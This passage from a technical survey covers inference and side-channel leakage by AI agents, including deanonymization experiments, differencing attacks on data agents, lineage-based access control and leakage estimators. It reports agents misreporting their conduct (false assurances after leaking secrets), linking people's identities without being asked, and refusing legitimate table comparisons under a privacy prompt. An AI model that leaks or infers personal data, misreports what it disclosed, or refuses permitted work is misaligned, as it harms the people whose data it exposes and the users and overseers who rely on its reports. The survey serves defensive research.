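The last option hides the most, but it stops the agent from using the codes to match records. Fresh randomness is safe here, unlike in the pricing study by Li and colleagues, because a keyed code doesn't narrow the range of possible values. The agent must not be able to get the key or use it indirectly. If all records share a key, and the agent can create a test record for each band and read the codes, it can work out the band of any other record whose code it sees.

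### Labels that depend on the secret

If a system applies the label "restricted" only to bands 13 and above, the label reveals as much as the status line did in the three-line program. A list of permitted readers can also reveal information. For example, an employment lawyer's name on the list for Dev's file suggests a dispute.

The agent may be able to infer a label it never sees. In FIDES, the planner built by Costa and colleagues, labels determine which fields go into variables. If one employee's band arrives as plain text and another's as a variable name, the agent knows that the labels differ. Inferring a label is harmless if the label depends only on the column, but it gives the agent information about the hidden value if the label depends on that value.

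The simplest remedy is to give every entry in a column the same label, whatever its value. This restricts some harmless entries, so the agent can do less with junior employees' records.

### A lineage-based access scheme

Checking a result's lineage, the record of what data it was derived from, can catch leaks that checking only its labels would miss. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju and Vissa, 2026) describes a finance agent that uses customers' incomes to produce a list of 12,400 "high-value customers" and saves it in a shared memory. A marketing agent with no access to incomes then asks for high-value customers. An ordinary shared memory would return the list, because it contains no incomes and has no sensitive label.

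The scheme stores each result with its lineage (the tables, columns and filters that produced it). When an agent asks for a result, the system checks saved versions from newest to oldest and returns the first one that involves no sensitive columns the agent is barred from reading. If none qualifies, the agent has to compute a new result from columns it may read.

Sangaraju and Vissa prove that if the lineage is complete, the system never returns a result derived from a sensitive column that the requester is not allowed to read. This follows directly from the check, and they call it a conditional design guarantee, not an empirical finding.

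In the simulations of two invented workloads, an ordinary shared memory leaked in 18.8% and 25.5% of cases. The lineage check cut this to zero, as the proof requires, but memory then answered only about 82% of requests, down from 95.8%. Sangaraju and Vissa acknowledge that the leak rates reflect their workloads and aren't estimates for real companies.

A more informative simulation removed part of the lineage. When the system recorded only half of the columns, the leak rates in the two workloads were 16.3% and 10.3%. They fell to zero once it recorded 75% of the columns in one workload and 90% in the other.

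Sangaraju and Vissa also tested the scheme with an agent that queried a sample business database, using software to extract the lineage from the agent's queries. None of the nine requests caused a leak, but nine is too few to estimate a leak rate. The software may also miss columns when a query uses a database view, which is a saved query that other queries can use like a table. It may record the view's name without the columns behind it. The system blocks a result when extraction fails, so Sangaraju and Vissa argue that such gaps cause only unnecessary blocking. But if the software records a harmless-looking view name and reports no failure, the system wouldn't block the result.

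The guarantee doesn't cover a risk score computed from income if the lineage omits that connection. It also applies to each request separately, so an agent could combine several permitted results to work out a hidden value.

Showing the lineage to the agent can create a new leak. The label "high-value customer" is vague, but if the lineage includes the filter "income above 100,000", the agent can infer that all 12,400 people on the list have incomes above that amount.

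### Separate records for auditors and agents

To find out whether an agent worked out Dev's salary by subtraction, an auditor needs a record of exactly which groups the agent asked about and when. Deleting those records would protect the salary from the agent but make a past leak harder to discover.

The usual solution is to keep the full record where the agent can't read it. In Sangaraju and Vissa's scheme, the memory system checks the lineage and never returns a rejected result or logs its value. FIDES also checks its labels outside the model, so neither design requires the model to read the metadata that protects the data.

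Encryption can keep users' views separate when the records have to leave the organisation's own systems. CPS-VO, an online archive of security research, lists a design that encrypts lineage records so that each user can query only the parts they have permission to see, even after the records move to another machine. However, the design uses searchable encryption, and Kellaris and colleagues found that most systems of that type reveal their access patterns to whoever stores the data.

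Some agents need a log for their work, such as looking for unusual activity. The system can give such an agent a copy with new random identifiers in every entry, while the auditor keeps the key that links them to real records. The agent then can't tell whether two queries returned the same person, so it has only the counts. Kamara and colleagues' attackers had no success with counts alone. The agent also can't notice that somebody opened the same file fifty times, so a separate program with access to the full log would have to detect that and alert it. The program's rule for sending alerts must not depend on the hidden values.

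## What AI agents have been shown to reconstruct

A defender who checks each file size, error code, total and log entry separately can miss what an agent learns by combining them. Suppose Dev's band is hidden from the staffing agent. The agent is allowed to read the travel policy, which gives business-class flights to bands 11 and above, and an expense report that shows Dev flying economy. It is also allowed to read the list of mentors, who must be in band 9 or above, and Dev is on it. The flight leaves ten possible bands and the mentor list leaves eight, but together they leave only bands 9 and 10.

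The mosaic problem arises when items that are harmless alone reveal a secret together. The name comes from intelligence analysis, where unclassified pieces can add up to classified information. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) applies the idea to a single agent with several tools. The agent might read a user's bank statements, calendar, contacts and search history, then state a sensitive conclusion that none of those tools returned.

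Access rules usually judge one request at a time, so they are bad at preventing disclosures that need two or more responses. Lahjouji and Colaco call such a disclosure "composition" and find that step-by-step controls address it less than any other kind of leak. Tallam (2026) points out in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* that composition needs no attacker. An agent may have permission to read two datasets even though nobody has decided whether it should be allowed to know what they reveal together.

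The trackers that defeated minimum group sizes in databases exploited the same weakness. However, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that the database remedies, such as auditing queries and adding noise, don't transfer directly to an agent that combines e-mails, calendars and support tickets.

### Matching film ratings to people

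Netflix published its customers' film ratings with the names removed. In 2008 Narayanan and Shmatikov showed that someone who knew a few of a customer's ratings could often find that customer's record. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with AI agents in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*.

The researchers drew 1,000 customers at random and built a clue about each from two to eight of the customer's ratings. To imitate imperfect knowledge, they gave each rating a 50% chance of moving by one star and shifted its date by up to 21 days. The agent received the clue and the 1,000 anonymous records, and could run code but not search the web. The table shows how often it picked the right record, averaged over three samples of customers.

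| Ratings in the clue | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 | Classical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.0% | 97.3% | 98.3% to 98.8% |
| 6 | 97.4% | 93.1% | 96.7% to 97.1% |
| 4 | 94.8% | 97.3% | 90.5% to 91.8% |
| 2 | 79.2% | 53.3% | 56.0% to 60.2% |

A random guess would be right once in 1,000 tries, so even two noisy ratings revealed a lot. The agents needed only general instructions in English, whereas the classical method is a formula that experts designed for this task.

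Ko and colleagues give two figures for the classical method, one for accepting dates that differed by up to 14 days and one for up to 21. They compare GPT-5's 79.2% with the lower figure, 56.0%, but the higher one, 60.2%, is the fairer comparison because its tolerance matches the noise they added. The classical method also gives no answer unless one record clearly stands out, so some of its failures may be cases where it didn't guess.

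Claude 4.5's result with two ratings varied by about 19 percentage points between samples, so it is unclear whether it did better or worse than the formula. In its failed runs, it often didn't choose between several remaining candidates. GPT-5 more often chose one using weak evidence, such as which dates were closest. Both models had the same information, so the gap between their results came from how they used it.

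### Naming people from searches and interviews

The Netflix agents chose from a fixed list, but Ko and colleagues also tested an agent that had to find candidates itself. For this test they used search histories that AOL published in 2006 with numbers in place of names. They removed histories in which people had searched for their own names, then selected 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. A Gemini agent with web access read each history and tried to name the person who had made the searches.

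The researchers confirmed 10 identities by checking public evidence against the searches. In one case, the agent combined clues about a person's specialised profession, local institutions and preferred venues. Each clue fitted many people, but only one person in the public records fitted all of them.

The researchers chose histories rich in clues, so ten out of 40 is not a success rate for ordinary users. They also had no list of correct answers and did not report how many names were wrong, so the result shows that an agent can identify people from their histories, but not how often the names it gives are correct.

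Two other studies used interviews in which 125 scientists described how they use AI. Anthropic published the interviews in December 2025 with some details redacted. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found 24 interviews that mentioned published work and had an agent search the web for that work. The agent returned seven high-confidence matches, and Li accepted six after checking them by hand. Some were theses, whose single author had to be the interviewee, whereas a paper with several authors only narrowed the possibilities to those authors.

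Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. In several interviews, the AI interviewer's follow-up questions drew out details that together identified the project, though no single answer did. Anthropic told Li that the participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran their own agent on 33 of the interviews. It named 11 scientists, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they acknowledge that nobody can fully verify these matches.

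Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News. These users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so the correct answers were known. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an agent with web search. The agent named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

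People who publish a link to their real name aren't trying to hide, so Lermen and colleagues expect a lower success rate for other users. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay about the same, so a larger share of the agent's answers would be wrong. If it correctly identified 7% of these users and named the wrong person for another 7%, half its answers would be wrong.

### How clues add up

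Lermen and colleagues also measured how identification improves with more clues. They took Reddit users who had discussed films in several communities and split each person's comments into two profiles. A series of language models then tried to match the profiles among 9,781 users. With the system set so that 90% of its matches were correct, it found 3.1% of the users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. A defender who approved the release of each film title separately, because one title reveals very little about who wrote a comment, would therefore expose nearly half of the users with ten or more shared films.

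GPT-5.2 also found more users from the same comments at higher reasoning effort. At a stricter setting, where 99% of matches were correct, it found 1.4% of all users at low effort and 2.8% at high effort.

In a third test, the system searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for matches to 987 LinkedIn profiles. It found 45.1% of the right accounts at the 99% setting, compared with 0.1% for a version of the classical Netflix method. Part of this gain came from having more information rather than from better reasoning. The models used summaries of everything the users had written, while the classical method used only a list of attributes such as cities, employers and programming languages.

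### Linking people without being asked

In all these tests, the researchers told the agent to find a match. A defender also needs to know whether an agent will do this during other work without being told to.

Ko and colleagues built a benchmark called InferLink. Each test contains two tables of ten people, one with customer numbers and one anonymous, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five columns. Three are broad, such as the type of product bought, and two are distinctive, such as an unusual number of refunds. They made 20 pairs of tables for each of three kinds of clue: personal habits, times and places, and a mixture.

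Each pair of tables was used with three requests. The first asked for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. The second asked the agent to find anyone who appeared in both tables, and the third asked it to find a particular customer in the anonymous table. The results table shows how often each model identified the right person.

| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
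|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anybody in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular customer | 72% | 85% | 98% |

During ordinary analyses, Claude 4.5 linked the right person in 16 of 20 cases based on personal habits, 14 of 20 based on times and places, and 16 of 20 based on a mixture of both. How much these counts show depends on how often a guess would succeed.

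The design of Ko and colleagues' study encouraged agents to link people across two tables. The study kept only tasks that needed both tables, and an obvious way to compare people's reviews with their spending is to match the rows. The conversations were also scripted to draw out a guess about identity. But the analyses didn't require linking. GPT-5 scored 0.87 out of 1 for completing them while linking people in only 13% of cases.

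GPT-5 found the match 85% of the time when asked to, so its low rate during ordinary work reflects its tendencies more than its ability. A defender who watched it only during routine analysis would seriously underestimate what it could infer from the same tables if the request changed.

Few agents objected to the direct requests. Claude 4.5 refused at most 10% for any kind of clue. GPT-5's refusal rate was highest, at 25%, when the request combined a particular customer with times and places. Ko and colleagues suggest that this combination looked like surveillance.

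Real tables are usually much longer than ten rows and may contain several people with similar records. InferLink doesn't include them, so its rates are likely higher than an agent would achieve on a large customer database.

### Telling an agent to protect privacy

The easiest defence is to tell the agent not to make the inference. Ko and colleagues repeated the InferLink tests with a system prompt that forbade the agent from using shared columns to link records. The prompt also included instructions to refuse requests to identify someone and to offer group statistics instead.

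| Request and model | People identified | Score for completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 | 77% → 7% | 0.97 → 0.92 |
| Ordinary analysis, GPT-5 | 13% → 0% | 0.87 → 0.77 |
| Find a particular customer, Claude 4.5 | 98% → 3% | 0.99 → 0.45 |
| Find a particular customer, GPT-5 | 85% → 2% | 0.87 → 0.82 |

The instruction worked well, but how much it lowered scores depended on the model. Claude 4.5's score fell only slightly on ordinary analyses, but it fell by more than half on the last request because the model also refused legitimate comparisons between the tables. o4-mini still identified the customer in 20% of cases.

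The prompt behind these results included a warning about the exact risk in the test: the agent would receive one identified and one anonymous dataset, and some attributes could connect them. A personnel office that hides Dev's band may not have thought of the travel policy and the mentor list, so it couldn't write an equally specific warning.

The scoring also counted only identities that the agent stated, so an agent that worked out the match but didn't state it would pass. An instruction of this kind can limit what an agent tells other people, but it can't keep the value from the agent itself, because the agent still sees every clue.

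In *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026), agents answered 1,001 research questions, most of which needed both private company documents and public web pages. A second model, the observer, saw only the agent's web searches. In one example, the agent searched twice for the growth in a grocer's online traffic in 2020, then searched for something else that involved the figure 15%. The observer could infer that the traffic had grown by 15%, although none of the searches stated the growth rate. Gurung and colleagues also found that privacy instructions had inconsistent effects across models.

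Training reduced leaks more than instructions did. When Gurung and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with a penalty for revealing searches, the share of tasks with a leak fell from 34.0% to 6.5%, and correct answers rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. Training for correct answers alone made the leaks worse. The leak rates include partly correct inferences, and one part of the test made the observer's task easier by giving it the private questions, so that it only had to supply the answers.

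In this study the agent was the source of the leak, but the observer was also a language model, and it inferred hidden company facts from searches that merely depended on them. This is closer to reading a side channel than to matching two sets of film ratings, although the searches were still meaningful text.

### Permitted queries to a database

In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that turn a user's questions into database queries. One of their examples uses differencing, as with the payroll totals, to find the tax paid by the only taxpayer in a region.

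This attack was tested in two forms. In the first, the user plans the queries, sends them one by one and combines the answers, while the agent only fetches data. In the second, the user states a general goal, and the agent chooses the queries and combines the results. The second form is better evidence of what an agent can infer, because the agent does the reasoning.

The researchers wrote 25 attacks of each form, covering five databases. They ran the attacks on DB-GPT, an open-source data agent, with four models, and on two commercial services in May 2026. The table shows the share that succeeded.

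| System | User plans the queries | Agent plans the queries |
|---|---|---|
| DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% | 40% |
| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 4% |
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 28% | 8% |
| DB-GPT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 8% |
| Google BigQuery | 12% | 12% |
| Databricks Genie Code | 0% | 4% |

Each attack counts for 4 percentage points, so the two Databricks figures differ by a single attack. Zero successes in 25 attacks is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. The gap for Gemini 3 Flash is much larger, at eight successes compared with one. DeepSeek-V3.2 did almost as well when it planned the queries itself as when the user planned them.

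A low rate in the last column may mean that the agent refused, chose the wrong queries or combined the answers incorrectly. The results don't separate these causes, so a low rate doesn't show that the model is unable to plan such queries. Databricks often cited a policy when it blocked attacks of this general type, which suggests that refusal played a part there.

The successes are also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it had any unauthorised effect, even one confined to a single reply, so a success doesn't always mean that the agent recovered an exact value. Both forms of attack also exploited database accounts that could read more than the user was allowed to see, so some agents may have read a protected record directly instead of deducing it. If the personnel office removes Dev's band before the agent's account can reach it, the agent can learn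 the band only by deducing it.

Wang and colleagues conclude that information leaks over the course of a whole session, so a control has to track what all the answers reveal together. A query budget does this when an agent only requests totals from one database, but no equally simple count works for an agent that also reads documents and e-mails.

### Fragments held by several agents

An organisation could try to prevent such combinations by giving each agent only part of the data. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests what happens when another agent questions them all. In the paper's example, one agent knows which customer number belongs to John, another knows that this customer bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and a third knows from insurance claims that John has no diagnosed heart condition. The questioner concludes that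 John is privately checking for heart trouble, which is plausible but not certain, since he could have bought the items for a relative.

Patil and colleagues wrote 119 scenarios in which reaching a conclusion required data from several agents. The conclusion was sensitive in some scenarios and harmless in others. The questioner was always the model Qwen3-32B, and the researchers gave it a correct plan of what to ask. The results therefore show what leaks when an agent is given the right questions, not whether it would think of them itself.

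The table below compares several ways for the other agents to decide whether to answer. Each cell gives the share of sensitive scenarios in which the questioner failed, then the share of harmless ones in which it succeeded, so a good defence scores high on both.

| How the agents decide | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step about their own data | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
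| Also check a list of sensitive combinations and past queries | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Also estimate what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| One agent votes several times, and any "no" blocks the answer | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| All agents share their histories and vote, and any "no" blocks the answer | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

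In the first row, with Qwen3-32B as the defender, the questioner failed in 31.1% of sensitive scenarios and the same share of harmless ones. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, both figures were 34.1%. These defenders apparently made no distinction between the two kinds of scenario, and the failures were probably the questioner's own mistakes rather than successful defenses. Only GPT-5 blocked many sensitive inferences without further help.

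Estimating the questioner's aims stopped most leaks but also blocked more harmless work. Patil and colleagues favour the shared vote as the best balance. If stopping leaks and allowing harmless work count equally, the shared vote ranks first only with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Repeated votes by one agent did slightly better with Qwen3-32B, as did the simple check of past queries with GPT-5.

The shared vote also gives every agent the fragments that the organisation wanted to keep apart, because each agent sees the others' earlier answers when judging the next question. This is acceptable if the organisation trusts its agents and fears only the questioner. If it wants to keep the conclusion from all of them, a separate program would have to hold the record of past answers.

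All these defences except the first rely on a list of sensitive combinations that somebody wrote in advance, so they offer much less protection against combinations nobody anticipated.

### From content to side channels

The agents in these studies combined ratings, searches, interviews, totals and purchases, all of which have an obvious meaning. None of the experiments asked an agent to infer a value from a file size or a response time. But if an agent recognised a slow payroll lookup as a sign of seniority, combining that clue with a mentor list would be much like the tasks above.

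Newer models have replaced most of those tested, including o4-mini, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tested models' successes are a reasonable guide to the least that current models could do when asked, especially since extra reasoning effort raised the success rate with the same data. The rates at which they linked people without being asked are less likely to apply to newer models. GPT-5 did better than Claude 4.5 on the hardest Netflix task but linked far fewer people during ordinary work, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily make more unrequested inferences.

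In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They created 1,000 fictional users and had an agent carry out four tasks for each, with real tools for travel, health, shopping and career learning. An observer model, which did not see the conversations, guessed 17 facts about each user. It was right 17.97% of the time without any record of the tool calls, 26.25% with the record from one task, and 32.77% with the records from all four.

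Most of the useful evidence was in the content of the calls. The baseline record showed only the order of the calls and metadata such as tool names and descriptions. Adding what the agent sent to the tools raised accuracy by 13.18 percentage points over this baseline, and adding what the tools returned raised it by 10.01. Only 35 of the observers' 16,000 guesses at specific identifiers were correct. The records contained no response times.

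## Measuring whether an agent uses a channel

Some of the experiments with AI agents measured what an agent could infer when asked, and others measured what it inferred without being asked. A defender who confuses the two could see that an agent did not infer a withheld value unprompted and wrongly conclude that it couldn't.

| Question | In the staffing example | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
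| What does the signal contain? | Do lookup times differ between bands? | Estimate the leakage from many trial runs |
| What can a given agent extract when asked? | Can the agent name the band from the lookup times? | Compare its guesses with guesses made without the signal |
| What does it infer unasked? | Does it mention Dev's seniority in a routine report? | Give it ordinary requests about data with a known answer |
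| What does it act on? | Does it send Dev's plan to a director because a lookup was slow? | Run the same task with the information present and absent |

The answer to the first question limits the others, because no agent can learn more from a signal than the signal contains. The other answers can differ widely. For example, GPT-5 found most of the InferLink matches when asked but few during ordinary work. An agent can also act on an inference it never states.

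### Estimating leakage from trial runs

If a tool is too complicated to analyse by reading its code, a tester can run it many times with known secrets and record the outputs. *A Tool for Estimating Information Leakage* (Chothia, Kawamoto and Novakovic) describes leakiEst, which estimates leakage from such records. It counts how often each output follows each secret, fills in the table of probabilities from these counts, and calculates the mutual information or min-entropy leakage.

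Small samples make the leakage look too high. Suppose lookups are fast or slow at random, whatever the band. A tester who runs the tool once for each of the 16 bands might see eight fast lookups and eight slow ones. The counts then suggest that the lookup time sorts the bands perfectly into two groups, which would be a leak of 1 bit, but the true leakage is zero. With more runs, the average error in this example is roughly

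15 / (2*n* ln 2) bits

after *n* runs, or about 0.07 bits after 160 runs and 0.007 bits after 1,600. The 15 is (16 − 1) × (2 − 1), from the 16 bands and two outcomes, so a signal with more possible outputs needs more runs.

leakiEst corrects for this bias. It also calculates how high an estimate could plausibly be if the tool leaked nothing, and reports a leak only if the actual estimate is higher. Chothia and colleagues tried it on two programs that each generated two numbers from 1 to 10, displayed the first and kept the second secret. In the program with a weak random number generator, the first number revealed about 0.5 bits about the second, and the leak was clear after about 150 runs. With a stronger generator, leakiEst found no evidence of a leak, although this doesn't prove that there was none.

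They also tested electronic passports, which took longer to reject a replayed message if it came from an earlier session with the same passport. Anyone who had recorded one such message could use this delay to recognise the passport later. leakiEst detected the leak from 100 timings. The researchers then padded the delays to make the average response times equal, but leakiEst still found a small leak because the individual times followed a different pattern. A defender who compares only the average lookup times for junior and senior staff could miss such a leak. leakiEst no longer found a leak in the passport when it finished processing each message before rejecting it.

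Chothia and colleagues warn that if the number of secrets multiplied by the number of outputs is in the hundreds, a reliable estimate may take tens of thousands of runs. *Assessing Web Fingerprinting Risk* (2024) gives a stricter rule. To be 95% sure of measuring mutual information to within 1 bit, a tester needs 30,000 samples, or three times the number of secret–output pairs if that is larger. This guarantee isn't useful when the only outputs are fast and slow lookups, because two outputs can leak at most 1 bit. leakiEst can give tighter intervals because it uses an approximation that works well when there are many runs for each pair.

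The correction can be wrong. Biondi, Kawamoto and colleagues (2018) found in *Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow* that LeakWatch, a related tool, miscalculated the bias when the tester already knew how common each secret was. Their tool, HyLeak, needs less sampling because it analyses some parts of a program exactly and runs trials only on the rest.

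### When most outputs occur only once

Counting works badly for a signal such as a response time in microseconds, because most values occur once or never. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) instead trains a classifier to guess the secret from the output, then measures its error rate on runs not used in training. With enough data, this error rate approaches the Bayes risk, the lowest error rate any observer could achieve. The Bayes risk is 1 minus the conditional vulnerability, so it gives the min-entropy leakage.

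F-BLEAU's main classifiers use nearest neighbours. Given a lookup that took 812 microseconds, for example, such a classifier finds the recorded lookup with the closest time and guesses that lookup's band. In a simulated system with 100 secrets and 10,000 outputs, this method needed 333 examples to get within 5% of the true error rate, while counting needed 35,016. In a noisier system, both needed about 153,000. Nearest neighbours can do worse than counting if similar outputs come from different secrets. No method is best for every system, so F-BLEAU tries several and keeps the one whose estimate settles fastest.

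The two approaches can err in opposite directions. In a test on disguised locations where the true leakage was 1.988 bits, leakiEst estimated 2.585 bits and issued a warning that the sample was too small, while F-BLEAU estimated 1.862 bits. An underestimate is more dangerous for a defender, because a classifier that has not yet learned the pattern makes a leaky tool look safe.

F-BLEAU also gives no confidence intervals. Cherubin and colleagues applied it to about 1,000 timings from the padded passports. For two countries where leakiEst had found no evidence of a leak, F-BLEAU's classifiers were right 51% and 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Cherubin and colleagues treat both results as evidence of a working attack. But 1,000 coin tosses produce at least 51% heads more than a quarter of the time, so the 51% result is weak evidence.

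### What a given agent can extract

A signal can contain information that a particular observer can't use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory, the message contains as much information as the original text because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but an observer with limited computing power and no key learns almost nothing from it.

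Their measure of usable information depends on a set of prediction methods, *F*, that the observer is able to use. Each method assigns a probability to every possible secret, and the penalty is log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the true one. Let *L*₀ be the lowest average penalty that any method in *F* achieves without the signal, and *L*₁ the lowest with it. Then

usable information = *L*₀ − *L*₁.

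This quantity equals the mutual information if *F* contains every possible method. With a smaller *F*, it measures what an observer limited to those methods gains from the signal.

Under this definition, processing data can create usable information, as when decrypting a message makes it easier to interpret. An agent may learn nothing from a hash of Dev's payroll record unless it can run code to test the possible pay bands. A test result therefore applies only to the agent with the tools it had during the test.

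Suppose Dev is in band 14 and the status line reads "needs director's approval". An agent that gave each band a probability of 1/16 before reading the line had a penalty of 4 bits. If it then gives bands 13 to 16 a probability of 1/4 each, its penalty falls to 2 bits, a gain of 2 bits. If it misunderstands the line and lowers the probability of band 14 to 1/32, its penalty rises to 5 bits, a loss of 1 bit.

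*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses this single-case version of the measure, which can be negative. The average defined by Xu and colleagues can't be negative, because they require the set of methods to include one that ignores the signal. A real agent may not ignore a misleading signal, so a test of that agent can give a negative average.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also describes a conditional version, which counts only what a signal adds to what the observer already knows. A defender would use this version if the agent has already seen Dev's job title.

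Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated reliably from samples if the set of methods isn't too complex. The error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so a tester needs four times as many samples to halve it. The proof excludes predictions that give the true answer zero probability, since the penalty would be infinite.

### Scoring against a guess without the signal

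Many studies use a simpler score, the observer's accuracy with the signal minus its accuracy without it. The pricing study by Li and colleagues used this prior-only baseline with invented firms, whose true margins the researchers knew.

The baseline should come from the same agent, with the same tools and background information. A more capable agent may guess better both with and without the signal, so its two scores can differ by less than a weaker agent's even though it is right more often. As with min-entropy leakage, a defender needs both success rates.

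*Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) measured how much an observer's belief in the true answer changed. In one test, an agent held invented patient records and was told to keep mental health conditions private. A second model, the observer, talked to the agent about an insurance claim and tried to work out the patient's condition. To measure the observer's belief, the researchers had it guess from 20 resampled versions of the conversation and counted how often it gave each answer. The score was the share of correct guesses minus the share before the conversation.

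In conversations where the observer eventually identified the condition, its belief in the true answer rose by up to about 0.9. It rose by similar amounts at some points in conversations where the observer never made a correct final prediction. Scoring only final answers would have missed this partial or temporary knowledge.

Repeated answers show how consistent an observer is, but a consistent observer can be wrong. After a general discussion of depression, the observer answered "depression" every time for a patient whose actual diagnosis was adjustment disorder.

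### What an agent infers unasked

To test whether an agent makes an inference unprompted, researchers give it an ordinary task that doesn't require the inference. The ordinary analyses in Ko and colleagues' InferLink benchmark followed this design.

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* applies the same idea to 1,000 invented cases in the TOP-Bench benchmark. Each case has an ordinary request, six tools and a sensitive conclusion that the request neither mentions nor needs. In one example, an agent prepares an expense report from a restaurant charge, a calendar entry, a contact card and a search history, then tells the user's manager that the user may be looking for another job.

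A case was included only if no single tool result supported the conclusion but two or more together did. This requirement makes it unlikely that the agent copied the conclusion from one source. The agent chose tools based on their descriptions and then received stored results, so differences between live services couldn't affect the outcome.

Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6% of cases. The design contributed to this disclosure rate because every tool result needed for the task also contained a piece of the secret, so an agent that completed the task always received all the pieces. The paper acknowledges that the cases don't show how often this happens in real use.

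Four of the models also ran with their reasoning switched on. On average, the conclusion appeared in 81.4% of their final answers and 82.4% of their visible reasoning text. The similar averages suggest that these models rarely reached the conclusion in their visible reasoning and then kept it out of the answer. Neither figure would include an inference that a model never wrote down.

### What an agent acts on

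*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2026) tested whether private information affected what agents did on websites. The agent learned a secret on one site and then completed a task on another, where its choices could reveal that secret. In one example, it read that the user belonged to a trade union and then registered the user for a community event, either through the union or by choosing "Continue without an organization." The user had told it not to give any website personal details.

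AgentTell studied leaks from agents rather than to them. The agent read the secret openly and the second website was the observer, so the results don't show whether an agent can infer a hidden salary band from a delay. Its design still shows how to test whether a piece of information changed an agent's behaviour.

The researchers compared two kinds of session. In a loaded session, the agent learned the secret on the first site before going to the second. In a cold session, it went straight to the second. The leakage score is the share of loaded sessions in which the agent chose the option that matched the secret, minus the share of cold sessions in which it chose the same option. For example, if an agent chose the union in 90% of loaded sessions and 5% of cold ones, the score would be 85 percentage points.

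Several other controls ruled out simpler explanations:

- **Favourite answers.** The researchers repeated each task with every possible secret, so an agent that always picked the same organisation would usually be wrong.
- **Position on the page.** They shuffled the options in every session. An agent that always chose the same position would have matched the secret only 17.9% of the time.
- **Clues in the address.** They replaced names in web addresses with meaningless codes, so the agent had to read the page to learn the secret.
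- **Forced choices.** They checked that every option completed the task, including the general one that revealed nothing.

The evaluation covered 20 kinds of secret, 100 tasks and six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In the 7,630 loaded sessions, agents chose the option that matched the secret 61.1% of the time and the general option 31.2% of the time. In cold sessions, they chose the general option 87.2% of the time.

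Loaded and cold sessions differ in more than the secret, because only the loaded ones include an earlier task. Changing the secret while keeping the earlier task gives a cleaner comparison. Agents chose an option in 61.1% of sessions where it matched their secret and in 1.2% of sessions where they held a different one. This is strong evidence that the secret itself affected their choices.

Leakage scores varied widely by type of secret. They were below 3 points for the user's bank and health provider, but ranged from 72.8 to 95.6 for personal attributes, account settings and links to particular items. Scores also depended on whether the agent had needed the secret for its first task. In 13 scenarios where the researchers could make this comparison, the average score was 70.7 when the agent had needed the secret and 32.0 when it had only come across it. A single average from such a benchmark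 would therefore be a poor guide to how much an agent leaks any particular secret.

### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

In 34.5% of the 4,663 leaking sessions in AgentTell, the agent's final message falsely assured the user that it had disclosed no personal or account information. In one case, Claude revealed the user's subscription by opening a help guide for Premium subscribers, then told the user that it had used the plan name only internally, to choose the right guide.

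The agent may not have understood that its choice disclosed anything, so its false assurance may not have been a deliberate lie. Either way, a defender can't rely on such an assurance. The researchers discovered the leak from the website's access log, which recorded the page the agent opened.

Agents' stated intentions also predicted their behavior poorly. In 1,383 loaded sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share what it had learned, and in 784 of those (56.7%) it leaked the secret anyway. Similarly, a staffing agent might say it doesn't know Dev's band and still treat Dev as senior. Shahriar and colleagues recommend checking an agent's privacy assurances against its actions.

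### Tracing an inference to the signal

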